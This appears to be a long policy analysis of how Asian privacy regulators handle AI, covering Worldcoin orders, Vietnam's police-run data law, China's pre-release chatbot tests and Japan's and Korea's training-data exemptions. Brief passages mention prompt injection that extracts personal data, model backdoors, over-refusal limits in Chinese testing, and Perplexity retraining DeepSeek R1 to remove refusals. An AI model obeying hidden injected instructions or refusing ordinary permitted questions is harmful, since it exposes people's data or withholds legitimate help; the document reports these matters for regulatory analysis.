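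This last finding has the same weakness as the Thai committee's second reason. Staff can confirm that someone is human but not that she hasn't already signed up, and the PCPD did not say which less intrusive method would detect a person who signed up at all six sites. According to Hong Kong Free Press, the Worldcoin Foundation, which ran the project with Tools for Humanity, said it was "disappointed" and that the authorities had overlooked its privacy protections.

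South Korea's PIPC found several of the same faults but did not stop the scanning. Until 22 March 2024, World had no Korean version of its consent form, according to The Block's *South Korea fines Worldcoin and Tools For Humanity for data privacy violations*. World also had not told people why it collected their data, how long it would keep it, or that the data was going abroad. The commission fined the foundation 725 million won and Tools for Humanity 379 million. It required separate consent for iris data, a way for people to delete it, and age checks (Chakwon's *Personal Information Protection Commision Fined And Issued A Corrective Order On WorldCoin* (2024)).

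The Korean penalty was about 36,800 won, or $28, for each person scanned, against about 150 won for each person in the Kakao Pay case. Blockhead's *Worldcoin Fined in South Korea Over Privacy Laws* (2024) reported that the company's privacy chief was still "gratified" by the findings. A company can translate a form and add a delete button, but changes like these would not resolve a finding that it should not be scanning people at all.

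The Philippines' National Privacy Commission began investigating in February 2025. Its order was dated 23 September but became public only in early October, so some reports give the later date. According to Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025), Tools for Humanity said the order came after a year-long compliance process and that it would ask the commission to reconsider.

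Indonesia had no working privacy authority, but its communications ministry suspended World's service after complaints from the public. The ministry acted on the grounds that one local company had not registered as an operator and that World had used another legal entity to run its services, according to MLex's *Crypto project Worldcoin, WorldID suspended in Indonesia over irregularities* (2025). The suspension was preventive and did not involve a ruling on privacy.

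The Thai PDPC said its decision was in line with international practice and listed South Korea and Indonesia among the countries that had suspended the technology. South Korea had not suspended it, as Coinspeaker's *Worldcoin and Tools for Humanity Fined $830K by South Korea* (2024) reported at the time, and Indonesia had acted over registration. The Philippine order was the closest Asian precedent for the Thai decision.

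Other governments only issued warnings. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, warned the public about World ID in 2024. Taiwan's digital ministry raised concerns about the sensitive data World ID collects, according to CryptoCity's *世界幣碰壁!泰國勒令World ID暫停當地業務,數發部也曾示警個資疑慮*.

### Can people sell their consent?

The Thai and Philippine authorities both held that payment had made consent invalid. The Philippine commission found that World had exploited people's poverty (Damazo-Santos, 2025, *Philippines orders Tools for Humanity to halt World App operations, data sharing*). In Indonesia the tokens were worth around 800,000 rupiah, or about $49 (Indonesian National Police, 2025, *Indonesia Suspends Worldcoin, World ID Amid Privacy Concerns*), a strong inducement for someone short of money. In Thailand, organised groups paid people to have their eyes scanned so that others could claim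 the tokens, and the people scanned may never have read a notice or opened the app.

But if payment always made consent invalid, supermarkets could not give discounts to customers who let them record their purchases, and medical researchers could not pay volunteers for samples. Poor people also have reason to resent an official who forbids them a trade that richer people don't need. The announcements in Bangkok and Manila set no maximum for an acceptable reward, so companies can't tell whether offering a small voucher for a face scan would also break the law.

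Payment for biometric data is most suspect when the sum is large for the person receiving it, when they don't understand what they are giving up, and when they can't undo the harm. World's offer fits this description fairly well, since nobody can replace an iris after a leak. The Hong Kong commissioner's reasoning was similar. It noted that people had to give biometric data to get tokens with monetary value, but found the collection unfair largely because people had too little information to make a real choice. South Korea's PIPC did not include the payment itself among the violations it announced.

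World could try to satisfy the Thai committee by ending the rewards and explaining the check for duplicates, though fewer people would probably come to be scanned. It would have to give up iris scans to satisfy the Hong Kong commissioner.

### Why the orders to stop worked

World can sign people up only by having them visit a device in a known place, so officials can go there, watch the staff and seize the device. Hong Kong's PCPD has no power to fine, yet World's signs were gone from its office in the Jordan district by the afternoon of the order. The PCPD also asked the public to report any scanner still in use, which works only because people would recognise one.

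South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek's app achieved less, because existing users could keep using the chatbot and the model stayed on servers abroad. A privacy authority can completely stop an AI service that has to keep collecting data from people in person, but it has much less control over a finished model that needs no further data from that country.

The same limit applies to the data World had already collected. The PCPD did not announce any order to delete the 8,302 people's images. The Thai PDPC did order deletion, but checking it requires knowing what World kept and where. World's country manager in the Philippines, Ryuji Wolf, said "We don't store, sell, or purchase biometric data". That is hard to reconcile with Bavaria Data Protection Authority for the Private Sector (2025). The Bavarian authority reprimanded the foundation for keeping iris codes as plain text in a database from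 July 2023 to May 2024 and ordered it to erase codes. World may have changed its storage since, or Wolf may have used "biometric data" to mean the original images. Either way, a regulator in Bangkok would need cooperation from abroad to confirm that a code no longer exists.

None of the five authorities announced a test of how accurately the Orb recognises people. Hong Kong's PCPD came closest to addressing accuracy. World's consent form warned that the system might wrongly conclude that someone had already signed up, but users had no way to report such an error. The PCPD treated this as a breach of the right to correct personal data. The PCPD could use that right to require a way to report errors, but it did not specify an acceptable error rate.

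### The rest of the Thai PDPC's AI record

World is the only AI case in which the Thai PDPC is known to have issued an order. In January 2025, Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) listed no enforcement by the regulator on AI. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Takeaways from Thailand's Data Privacy Day 2026* (2026), the PDPC's complaints centre had recorded 2,672 complaints by January 2026, and most of the violations the regulator had fined were weak security, late breach reports or missing paperwork. The regulator holds that the privacy act governs the personal data in AI systems but not AI itself.

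Its advice on AI goes much further than its enforcement. On 17 February 2026 it released non-binding draft guidelines and gave the public eight days to comment. Under the draft, a company using AI is responsible for the data even if it runs an open-source model someone else built, and should check where the model came from and whether it contains a backdoor. A supplier that trains on its customers' data for its own purposes also takes on full responsibility. Contracts should forbid such training and provide for deleting model weights.

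The draft also asks companies to carry out an impact assessment before building a high-risk system. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Seeks Feedback on Draft Data Protection Guidelines for AI* (2026) lists examples including large-scale training on sensitive data and generative AI that could produce defamatory or misleading content about people. A person should review a bank's decision to refuse credit, and a doctor should make the final decision on a diagnosis that affects a patient's life. Companies should test their systems for weaknesses and filter inputs and outputs. If an attacker hides instructions in a prompt and gets the system to reveal personal data, the company may have to report a breach.

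Under the draft, companies should delete a person's data from trained models where technically feasible, and protect the person in other ways where it is not. This gives developers about as much leeway as Singapore and South Korea do.

In July 2026 the committee's chair, Thienchai Na Nakorn, said that the privacy act already provided an enforceable framework for AI systems that process personal data. *Thailand urges businesses to use privacy law to strengthen AI governance* (Galvez, 2026) reported that the committee expected to publish its AI guidance later in the year. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency is drafting Thailand's AI law and released a new version in July, so the committee may not be the country's main AI regulator for long.

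The government's own AI programme may test the regulator's independence sooner. By August 2026, 1.13 million people had pre-registered for the digital ministry's TH-AI Passport, almost as many as World had scanned. Asked about the contract, payments and privacy, the ministry promised that personal data and usage records would stay in Thailand and that the scheme would follow the privacy act, according to Thai PBS's *TH-AI Passport* (2026). The PDPC, which is linked to that ministry, is not known to have inspected the scheme.

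## What changes when a police ministry or an internet regulator enforces privacy law, as in Vietnam and China?

A police department leads enforcement of Vietnam's data protection law: the Ministry of Public Security's Department of Cybersecurity and Hi-tech Crime Prevention (A05), according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Data Protection & Privacy 2027* (2026). China gives the job mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet and decides which chatbots companies may offer to the public. Both bodies can control what an AI system does in ways that the commissions in Seoul, Tokyo and Hong Kong cannot.

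### Vietnam's data protection law

The National Assembly's *Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025) took effect in Vietnam on 1 January 2026. It also covers foreign companies that handle Vietnamese citizens' data. A company generally needs consent before it collects personal data, and silence does not count as consent. The exceptions cover contracts, emergencies, security threats, the work of state agencies and other cases set by law. Unlike Singapore's law, it has no general exception for publicly available data, and it has nothing as broad as Korea's legitimate interest provision. A company may act without consent to defend its rights against someone who is infringing them, but it must prove that this was the case.

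A developer that scrapes Vietnamese forums starts in a weak position. The government's implementing rules, *Decree 356/2025/ND-CP implementation of Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025), entitle organisations to use personal data to research and develop AI if they follow the data protection rules. The decree appears to accept AI development as a legitimate purpose without removing the need for consent.

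Article 30 of Vietnam's privacy law covers AI and a few other technologies. Companies must sort their AI processing by level of risk and keep it consistent with "Vietnamese ethical standards and cultural traditions". The article also regulates what AI systems do, by banning anyone from building or using one that involves personal data to harm national defence, public order or other people's life, health, honour or property.

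The decree adds duties that resemble Korea's rights over automated decisions but apply more widely. A company must tell people when it processes their data automatically, explain how the algorithm works and how it affects their rights, and let them opt out. If an AI system infers something that helps identify a person, the company must protect the inference as personal data. Companies must also check their compliance every year and set up controls to stop people using AI to harm national security or social order.

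### A file at the police ministry

A company that launches a chatbot in Hanoi has 60 days from the first day of processing to send A05 an impact assessment describing the risks to people's data and the measures against them. If the data goes abroad, the company must file another assessment for the transfer. Under the law, using a foreign platform to process data collected in Vietnam counts as a transfer, so a shop that sends customer transcripts to an American chatbot must file one too, but a person who enters their own personal data into the same chatbot does not have to.

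The filing notifies A05 but does not request approval, so a company may have been running its chatbot for two months before A05 receives it. A05 can ask a company to fix an incomplete assessment. A company that never made one may have to stop processing data until it files and A05 confirms. Korea's prior adequacy review, by contrast, comes before launch.

Small firms and start-ups can put off the assessment for five years unless they directly handle sensitive data or the data of many people. Vietnam counts records of what people do on online services as sensitive data, so few chatbot businesses could use this exemption.

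These filings show the police which companies hold what data and where they send it. That information is useful for protecting people, but also to a ministry that might want the data itself. Companies must cooperate with the ministry's investigations into data violations and supply information. The law expressly lets A05 halt transfers abroad if it finds the data is being used in ways that may harm national defence or security. It has no matching clause for harm to the people whose data is sent, although a later decree lets officials stop transfers when a company has no consent or has not filed its assessment.

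There is a good case for having the police enforce privacy law. Organised criminals are often behind data theft, and VietNamNet's *Vietnam imposes steep fines on illegal trade of personal data* reported that 14.5 million Vietnamese accounts were compromised in 2024. A05 is a crime-fighting department, so unlike Japan's commission it does not have to persuade the police to take up a case.

### Small fines, long suspensions

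The law caps fines at 3 billion dong (about $114,000), with higher ceilings for trading in personal data and for unlawful transfers abroad. *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) sets the fines for particular violations. These fines have applied since 19 August 2026, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026), so by early December officials had been able to use them for less than four months.

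| Violation by an organisation | Fine | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| No yearly compliance check of an AI system | 20–50 million dong ($760–1,900) | None listed |
| No explanation of the algorithm, opt-out or risk classification | 50–70 million dong ($1,900–2,700) | Confiscate equipment; order the company to comply |
| No controls against misuse of AI that harms national security or social order | 70–100 million dong ($2,700–3,800) | Suspend the system for three to six months; take the proceeds |
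| Automated decisions that affect people's rights, without oversight or a way to ask for human review | 70–100 million dong ($2,700–3,800) | Suspend the system for three to six months; take the proceeds |
| Unlawful collection by technical means from 5,000 people or more | 500–800 million dong ($19,000–30,000) | Destroy the data; confiscate equipment |
| Transfer abroad without a required assessment, leading to a leak of data on a million people or more | 3–5% of revenue in Vietnam | Suspend transfers for six to twelve months |

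For a large AI company, losing its service for half a year would be a far heavier penalty than a fine of $3,800. The company could also forfeit the proceeds of unlawful processing, which the decree counts as all the revenue from the business that used the data, with no deduction for costs. A lender whose AI system rejects applicants without any human review could therefore pay a small fine and forfeit much more in revenue.

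Vietnam's law caps the fine for data transfers abroad at 5% of revenue, but the decree counts only revenue in Vietnam. It also limits these fines to transfers that lead to a leak of at least 10,000 people's data or that harm national security after an order to stop. A foreign AI company with $50 million of revenue in Vietnam would face a fine of at most $2.5 million, half the Singapore maximum.

The decree's article on AI does not list an order to destroy a model. A company must delete the personal data it processed unlawfully, and a credit bureau must also destroy scores it calculated without consent. To go as far as the Korean commission did with Alipay, an official would have to confiscate the model by arguing that it was a "means" of committing the violation.

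Vietnam spreads the power to punish very widely. An ordinary police officer on duty can impose up to 10% of the maximum data protection fine. Where the maximum is 3 billion dong, that is 300 million, three times the largest fine in the article on AI. The police chief of a commune, the lowest level of local government, can suspend a business's operations. The heads of the internal political security department and the coast guard can impose the maximum fine. Few of them are likely to be able to judge whether a company has explained its algorithm properly, and companies may well get different answers from different offices.

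The same decree punishes online speech. A person who shares "unverified information related to history and revolutionary traditions" faces a fine of 5–10 million dong ($190–380), and an organisation pays double. Website operators that do not remove unlawful content when the authorities ask can face suspension for up to three months. Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reported in May that the police ministry had drafted the decree partly to deal with deepfakes and AI-made misinformation. An AI company could therefore deal with the same officials about its users' privacy and about content the government dislikes. It is less clear whether a chatbot's private answer to one user counts as sharing information.

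### The science ministry's AI law

Vietnam's separate AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads and other ministries coordinate with it, according to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law does not name the police ministry.

Under this law, a company classifies its own AI system as low, medium or high risk and notifies the science ministry before launching a medium- or high-risk one. A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment. An outside body assesses some types, and the company may assess the rest itself. After a serious incident, the developer must fix, suspend or recall the system and report what happened. Officials can also order a suspension or recall. Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the duty to report incidents applies to AI systems in every risk class and covers deaths,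 serious harm to health and disruption of public services or national security.

The government's list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it has 46 entries: 31 in transport, seven concerning ethnicity and religion, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation. Chatbots are not a category of their own. Systems already in use have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in education, healthcare and banking.

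The AI law bans the use of data to train or run AI in violation of the data protection law, so a company that unlawfully scrapes training data breaks both laws. If the violation involves personal data, Decree 330 applies, and both the police and senior science ministry officials can impose its fines. Digital Policy Alert's *Decree implementing Law on AI including AI authority governance enters into force* (2026) describes further rules, in force since 1 May, under which several authorities share responsibility for AI. A company with a faulty AI product may therefore have to deal with both the police and science ministries.

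AI that serves only defence, security or encryption falls outside the AI law. If the police build a face recognition system solely for security, they do not have to notify the science ministry. The data protection law would not require them to get consent or file an impact assessment either. The public may not learn that the system exists, because AI for the internal work of Party, defence and security bodies need not appear on the national AI portal, according to the law firm Viet An Law.

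The police ministry that enforces the rules on training data also has a part in supplying that data. The AI law provides for a state database at the National Data Center for training AI, and Decree 330 lists the centre's director among the police officials who can impose fines.

### China's tests before release

China's Personal Information Protection Law makes the CAC the coordinator of privacy enforcement, alongside the police and other ministries. No commission in the region has matched the scale of its enforcement. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for violating data and security laws.

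The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gets its power over chatbots from rules other than privacy law. The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, but not systems that a company only develops or uses internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and file the algorithm with the CAC. In practice, this applies to almost any public chatbot.

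The company first tests its own model, then sends the CAC's provincial office the results, an account of its training data, the instructions it gave its data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials check the documents and try out the model, and the national office makes the final decision. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services.

A national standards committee set out the content of the tests in its Basic Security Requirements of February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", including subversion and damage to the country's image. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongdoing, and seven other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two concern unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. To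 pass, a company must show that its model does the following:

- gives acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions
- refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse
- refuses no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and religion

The last requirement exists because a cautious company could otherwise pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all.

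If a company discovers that its chatbot has produced unlawful content, the rules also require it to stop the output, take measures such as training the model further, and report to the authorities. In Korea, the pharmacist whom a chatbot wrongly calls a thief has to complain afterwards. In China, that answer should count as a failure in pre-launch tests because it damages her reputation, although a company can still pass if up to a tenth of the sampled answers fail.

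Chinese authorities have also acted against services already on the market. During a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC reported removing or otherwise dealing with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. In May 2025 a centre under the police ministry named the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan among 35 apps that had collected personal data improperly.

The CAC combined its two roles most closely in draft rules on human-like AI companions, which it published for comment in December 2025. The draft would require providers to remind users that they are talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if someone threatens suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion. A privacy commission could hardly have written the suicide rule, but it could have written the draft's requirement that providers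 get users' separate consent before training on their conversations.

Published weights are harder to control, because once a Chinese developer releases a model for download, people abroad can retrain it to discuss topics it used to refuse. The American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 model in February 2025.

### Is the limit in the statute?

China offers some support for the idea that a privacy regulator could also regulate what AI systems do if its legislature allowed it, since the CAC both enforces privacy law and tests model outputs. Paulger found in 2024 that policymakers in China, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia broadly agreed on five risks of generative AI: wrong answers, lack of transparency, misuse of personal data, malicious use and bias. Most of them still chose voluntary guidelines, so China's different approach does not come from a unique view of the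 dangers.

Even in China, the regulator's power over a model's answers does not come from privacy law. If the CAC had only the Personal Information Protection Law, it would find it about as hard as the Korean commission does to order a chatbot to stop giving dangerous advice. Vietnam is the more interesting case because its legislature wrote rules on conduct into its privacy law. However, Article 30 of that law applies only to AI systems that involve personal data. That probably covers any large language model, since its training text contains names, but perhaps not a model trained only on chemistry or software.

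The CAC's history also weakens the analogy. It had regulated online content for years before it took on the 2021 privacy law, so it already had staff, provincial offices and close supervision of internet companies. The commissions in Korea and Japan started with privacy, and their lawyers and breach investigators would have to learn to test models. China's experience gives no reason to think this would be easy, and Korea's commission is already short of investigators.

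### Whose interests the regulator serves

One objection is that the CAC's power over chatbots exists mainly to protect the Communist Party. The CAC is the office of a Party commission, and its test questions begin with threats to the political system. A privacy authority that gained the same powers under Party control would not become the kind of safety regulator that people outside China would want.

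A regulator's independence matters most when the state misuses data. Vietnam's law applies to state bodies, but it lets them handle data without consent for their official functions and refuse requests to delete that data. Those that do so must adopt procedures and check their own compliance. China's law also covers state bodies, but when one breaks the rules, a superior usually orders it to correct the problem and disciplines the people responsible. It does not face the fines that a company would.

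In Vietnam, the Ministry of Public Security enforces privacy law and is also likely to be one of the largest users of personal data. If the ministry were suspected of breaking the law, its own cybersecurity department, A05, would have to investigate it. Korea's privacy commission has no such conflict, and in January 2025 it fined the national court administration over a data breach. Democracies and independent regulators are not always stricter with the state, though. Singapore's privacy act does not cover public agencies.

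A regulator with a security mission can also use privacy rules against the people those rules should protect. Vietnam's law forbids handling personal data "with the purpose of opposing the State". An activist who keeps a list of people beaten by the police could be breaking it, even if everyone on the list consented to being included.

Some state interests coincide with public safety. Vietnam's duty to control misuse of AI would plausibly cover a chatbot that helps someone attack a power grid, a danger that most privacy laws do not address. But the duty's phrase "social order and safety" could also cover a chatbot that helps someone organise a strike. A company cannot tell from the text which of these the police care about, so the safest course is to block both.

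The testing methods could still be useful elsewhere without the political questions. An independent commission could use a published question bank, a pass mark and a penalty for refusing too many questions to check whether a chatbot reveals private data, defames people or encourages self-harm. Singapore's voluntary testing already covers some of this, but the authorities cannot use it to stop a launch.

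But amending the privacy statute might not be enough to give a privacy commission this power in South Korea or Japan, because both countries' constitutions prohibit censorship. Whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech is unsettled, and a company whose product failed a compulsory test before release would have good reason to ask a court to decide.

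## Why are privacy laws being relaxed for AI training, and what do the authorities gain?

In 2026, the year Vietnam's privacy law began to regulate AI, Japan and South Korea amended theirs to let developers train AI on personal data without the consent of the people it describes. Each country's privacy authority had proposed the change. According to Shin & Kim's *『2025년 개인정보보호위원회 주요 정책 추진계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025), South Korea's PIPC announced on 13 January 2025 that it wanted to let researchers use original data, with the commission's approval, where masked data would not suffice. By mid-March two lawmakers, one from each main party, had introduced bills, which a committee later merged. Japan's PPC included its proposal in the reform plan it published in January 2026.

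Regulators rarely ask for looser rules, but these authorities have, partly because each gets something in return. The Korean commission gets much more than the Japanese one.

### Why developers find consent unworkable

Uga, the Japanese administrative law scholar, told BUSINESS LAWYERS that a developer scraping the web can hardly avoid collecting sensitive data, and that getting consent from each person is unrealistic. The consent rule therefore deters conscientious companies most. He said that requiring consent before one company passes data to another further restricts AI developers.

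The complaint in Korea is mainly about masking. A Korean company that wants to reuse its customers' data for AI usually has to anonymise it or replace identifiers with codes. That works well for tables of purchases but badly for video, voice, images and free text. According to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야*, masking can destroy what the AI needs to learn, such as people's behaviour, surroundings and speech. For example, a delivery robot trained only on footage with blurred faces cannot learn that a pedestrian looking the other way may step into its path.

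Both governments also want to keep up with foreign competitors. Uga noted that the Trump administration strongly favours AI development and that the EU is changing its privacy regulation to make room for it. But the competitive argument would justify almost any relaxation, while the practical argument justifies it only where consent or masking fails. Korea's law makes companies prove that masking fails, whereas Japan's requires only that the project need the data.

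### Japan's exemption for creating statistics

Japan's new exemption covers "creating statistics and the like". Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, explains that this means deriving general trends or characteristics from large volumes of information, in a way that leaves out information about individuals and poses little risk to them. AI development qualifies if it fits that description.

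The exemption removes two consent requirements. A company can share personal data, including sensitive data, with another company without consent, even for a purpose it did not originally announce. A developer can also collect sensitive data that is already public, such as a medical history on an open web page, without consent. Government bodies get a similar power to share the data they hold.

Suppose three hospitals want a developer to train a model on their combined records to predict which patients will need to come back. Today they would generally need every patient's consent to hand over the records. Under the exemption, according to the PPC's outline of the implementing rules (October 2026), they would have to meet these conditions instead:

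- The hospitals and the developer publish their names and a description of the project, in a form that people can easily find.
- They agree in writing that the data is only for creating statistics or AI of this kind.
- The hospitals supply only what the project needs. They leave out high-risk data that it does not need, unless removing it is technically difficult.
- The developer uses the records for nothing else and generally may not pass them on.
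- The developer keeps the records secure, prevents anyone from reconstructing them and deletes them once it no longer needs them.

Patients can still complain, and under the Act's existing provisions they can ask for the use or supply of their records to stop. But nobody has to write to them, so they would have to find the notice first.

The finished model must also have no remaining link to particular people. The hospitals' model should meet this test easily, since it turns a patient's age and diagnosis into a probability and does not need to retain anyone's name. A general chatbot is a much harder case, because it can recount a politician's career from its training text, and language models sometimes memorise private people's details as well. The PPC already applies the same test to learned parameters, but it has not yet written the rules that will determine which kinds of AI development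 qualify.

Committees in the two houses of the Diet gave the government different instructions. In May a lower house committee resolved that the government should not interpret the concept so restrictively that the exemption shrinks in practice. In July an upper house committee asked only for a proper interpretation, and told the government to take full account of the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. A strict reading would help hospitals and banks but do little for companies building large language models, which most people have in mind when they talk about the AI race. If the PPC accepts output filters as enough, the exemption will cover chatbots, but how well the condition protects people will depend on how well the filters work.

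### The vote in the Diet

The upper house passed the bill on 10 July 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026). The coalition led by the Liberal Democratic Party voted for it, as did two opposition parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai. The Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Japanese Communist Party voted against.

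The government argued that Japan needs the data to compete and that results with no link to individuals do them little harm. Opponents replied that the government had not dispelled fears that the change would disadvantage the public. The exemption covers sensitive data such as criminal records, race and medical history, which some opponents had wanted to exclude. Opponents also criticised the new surcharge as too weak to deter abuse.

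The opponents had a good point about sensitive data. If the PPC wrongly decides that a kind of model keeps no link to individuals, the mistake matters far more for medical histories than for shopping records. But excluding sensitive data would also have excluded most medical research, and it would have left scrapers with the problem the government was trying to solve. The upper house committee instead asked the PPC to prioritize supervising companies that handle sensitive data under the exemption, and asked for clearer guidance on how the exemption fits with doctors' duty of confidentiality. These requests were made in a resolution, which doesn't bind the PPC as a statute would.

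Like the surcharge, the exemption must take effect by 17 July 2028, A&O Shearman notes.

### South Korea's exemption for original data

South Korea's exemption lets a company develop or improve AI with personal data it has already lawfully collected, without masking the data or getting new consent. The National Assembly passed it on 20 August 2026, the government promulgated it on 8 September, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027.

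The project has to meet three requirements. Anonymised or pseudonymised data must be inadequate for the job, and the company must have safeguards that meet standards set by decree. The project must also aim to serve the public interest, protect the people in the data or others, or benefit society, with a markedly low risk of unfairly harming anyone's interests. The PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), an unofficial English translation of its press release, joins the inadequate-data and public-interest requirements with "or", which would make the exemption far wider. According to Shin & Kim's article-by-article summary, the bill required both.

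The procedure has four stages, which 방 lists from the commission's July report to the president:

1. **Application.** The company describes the data, including how much there is, how sensitive it is, how long it will keep it, who will have access and whether it will go abroad. It explains why masked data will not work and what society gains. 장 advises companies not to rely on convenience or efficiency as the benefit.
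2. **On-site inspection and risk assessment.** If the project involves sensitive data or identity numbers and meets criteria in the decree, the company must assess the risks and submit the results before the commission decides.
3. **Decision.** An expert committee and then the commission consider the application. The commission can attach conditions, and it must publish the applicant's name, the main points of the project and a summary of the risk assessment. It can shorten the procedure for projects that are essentially the same as ones it has already approved.
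4. **Follow-up.** The commission must check periodically that the company is keeping to the terms, and can demand documents. It must stop the processing if the company obtained approval by deception, breaks the conditions or, without good reason, fails to start within six months.

*개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고* (이, 2026) reports that a draft government decree, open for comment from 23 November 2026 to 4 January 2027, fills in the safeguards and the review procedure. Companies would have to name a person responsible for the data and destroy the data once they no longer need it, according to *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (박진영, 2026).

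Approval exempts the project from many rules. According to Shin & Kim, these include limits on using data for new purposes, duties to tell people where their data came from and how the company has used it, and special restrictions on sensitive data, resident registration numbers and cameras. They also include rules on sending data to contractors abroad.

Until now, Korean companies that needed raw recordings have used the regulatory sandbox, which suspends particular rules for a trial, usually lasting two to four years. 권 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, a column by a patent attorney, describes trials that the science ministry approved on 6 May 2026. One lets a hospital system record video of severely injured patients in the trauma room, many of them unconscious, and ask for their consent afterwards. Another lets delivery robots learn from unblurred street footage. 권 writes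 that both trials clearly benefit the public, but that the patients and pedestrians did not apply to take part.

The PIPC argued that the exemption belonged in the privacy act because exemptions in laws meant to promote industry had not protected privacy well enough. The argument is sound, and putting the exemption there also moves decisions about raw data from a ministry that promotes technology to the PIPC. The sandbox still exists, so some companies may be able to choose whichever route is easier.

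### How Singapore and India compare

Singapore relaxed its consent rule earlier, in amendments that took effect in February 2021 and were not specific to AI. Under the business improvement exception, a company decides whether it may reuse its customers' data and does not have to apply to the commission or publish a notice. Under the research exception, a company may not use the results to make decisions that affect the people in the data.

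India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not cover personal data that the person concerned made public, or that a law required someone to make public. The statute's example is a blogger who posts her views on social media. The exclusion does not extend to what other people post about her, so a scraper could freely take her own posts but not a stranger's claim that she is a thief. No scraper can reliably tell the two apart across millions of pages. The act also exempts research and statistics that follow government standards, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person.

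| Country | Who decides | What the exemption waives | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The commission, project by project | Consent for new purposes; limits on sensitive data and identity numbers; individual notices; some rules on transfers abroad | Safeguards, the commission's conditions, an entry in the privacy policy, periodic checks |
| Japan | The company, within categories that the PPC will set | Consent to share data and to collect published sensitive data | Public notice, written agreement, one purpose only, security, deletion, no link to individuals |
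| Singapore | The company | Consent to reuse data for business improvement or research | A reasonable purpose, proof that anonymised data would not do, security |
| India | Nobody; the statute settles it | The whole act, for data the person published or the law required someone to publish | Other laws, such as copyright and criminal law |

Singapore's and India's authorities gain nothing from these exceptions. They don't learn which companies use the exceptions, and may hear about a project only after someone complains.

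### A licence to train

Shin & Kim call the Korean arrangement a de facto permit system, and the description fits. The PIPC has mostly dealt with AI companies after they launched a product, and had to find a fault before it could order a change. An applicant for the exemption has to persuade the PIPC that the project qualifies. If the company later breaks a condition, the PIPC can stop the processing without showing that anyone suffered harm.

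The commission will also inspect projects before training starts, and its published decisions will be the first official record of which Korean companies train AI on raw personal data and why. Because projects must have a public or social benefit, the commission will have to judge whether each one is worth having, which goes beyond ordinary privacy work. A fraud detector probably qualifies, but the commission could refuse an advertising model that predicts which customers are lonely, even if the company's security were perfect, because it probably doesn't meet the benefit requirement.

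*Trusting the regulator, not the rules* (Min, 2026), a commentary written before the final vote, objects that the amendment moves the decision from accountable companies to the regulator, and asks "Who supervises the supervisor?" If an approved dataset leaks, the commission will have to investigate a project it endorsed, and it may be slow to admit that its inspection missed something. Publishing each decision reduces this risk because outsiders can see what the commission knew, but a summary of a risk assessment may not include much detail.

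The commission may also lack the capacity to handle the many more applications that the exemption could attract. By 박's figures, it has made only about eight decisions a year under prior adequacy review, and it is already short of investigators. Shorter reviews for projects similar to approved ones would help, but a company could describe a new project so that it seems similar.

The licence is also narrower than the phrase "AI licensing" suggests. Developers need not apply if they train on public web pages, where they can rely on legitimate interest, or if they have consent or can work with masked data. The makers of the big chatbots train mostly abroad and may never apply. Approval covers only development, and the commission may attach conditions only to protect people's rights in their data and to ensure that companies handle it safely. On this wording, it could require a robot company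 to encrypt its street footage, but probably not to prove that the robot stops for children.

### Supervision afterwards in Japan

Japan's PPC will have influence mainly by writing the rules on which kinds of AI development qualify, what companies must publish and what safeguards they need. It will not see individual projects before they start, so it will in effect approve whole categories at once. This suits small companies, which won't need lawyers to prepare an application, and avoids a queue of applications.

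The PPC will also gain evidence, because companies that share data will have to publish notices and sign agreements that investigators can compare with what the developer did. Using the data for something else could lead to a surcharge. But the PPC will have to look for violations itself, and Uga doubts that its staff can catch them all. The upper house committee asked the PPC to monitor the notices, including those of foreign companies, and to demand reports where necessary. If the rules let companies post notices anywhere on their own websites, the PPC will first have to find them. Requiring companies to send it a copy would be a simple solution.

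In most cases, therefore, the company will decide whether its model keeps a link to any individual. The PPC may learn that the company was wrong only when someone finds their details in one of the model's answers. The PPC would then have to test the model, and it has not published any case in which it did so.

### Does waiving consent give away the lever?

Several of the strongest cases against AI systems in Asia were based on missing consent, so a law that waives consent might leave the authorities with nothing to enforce in similar cases.

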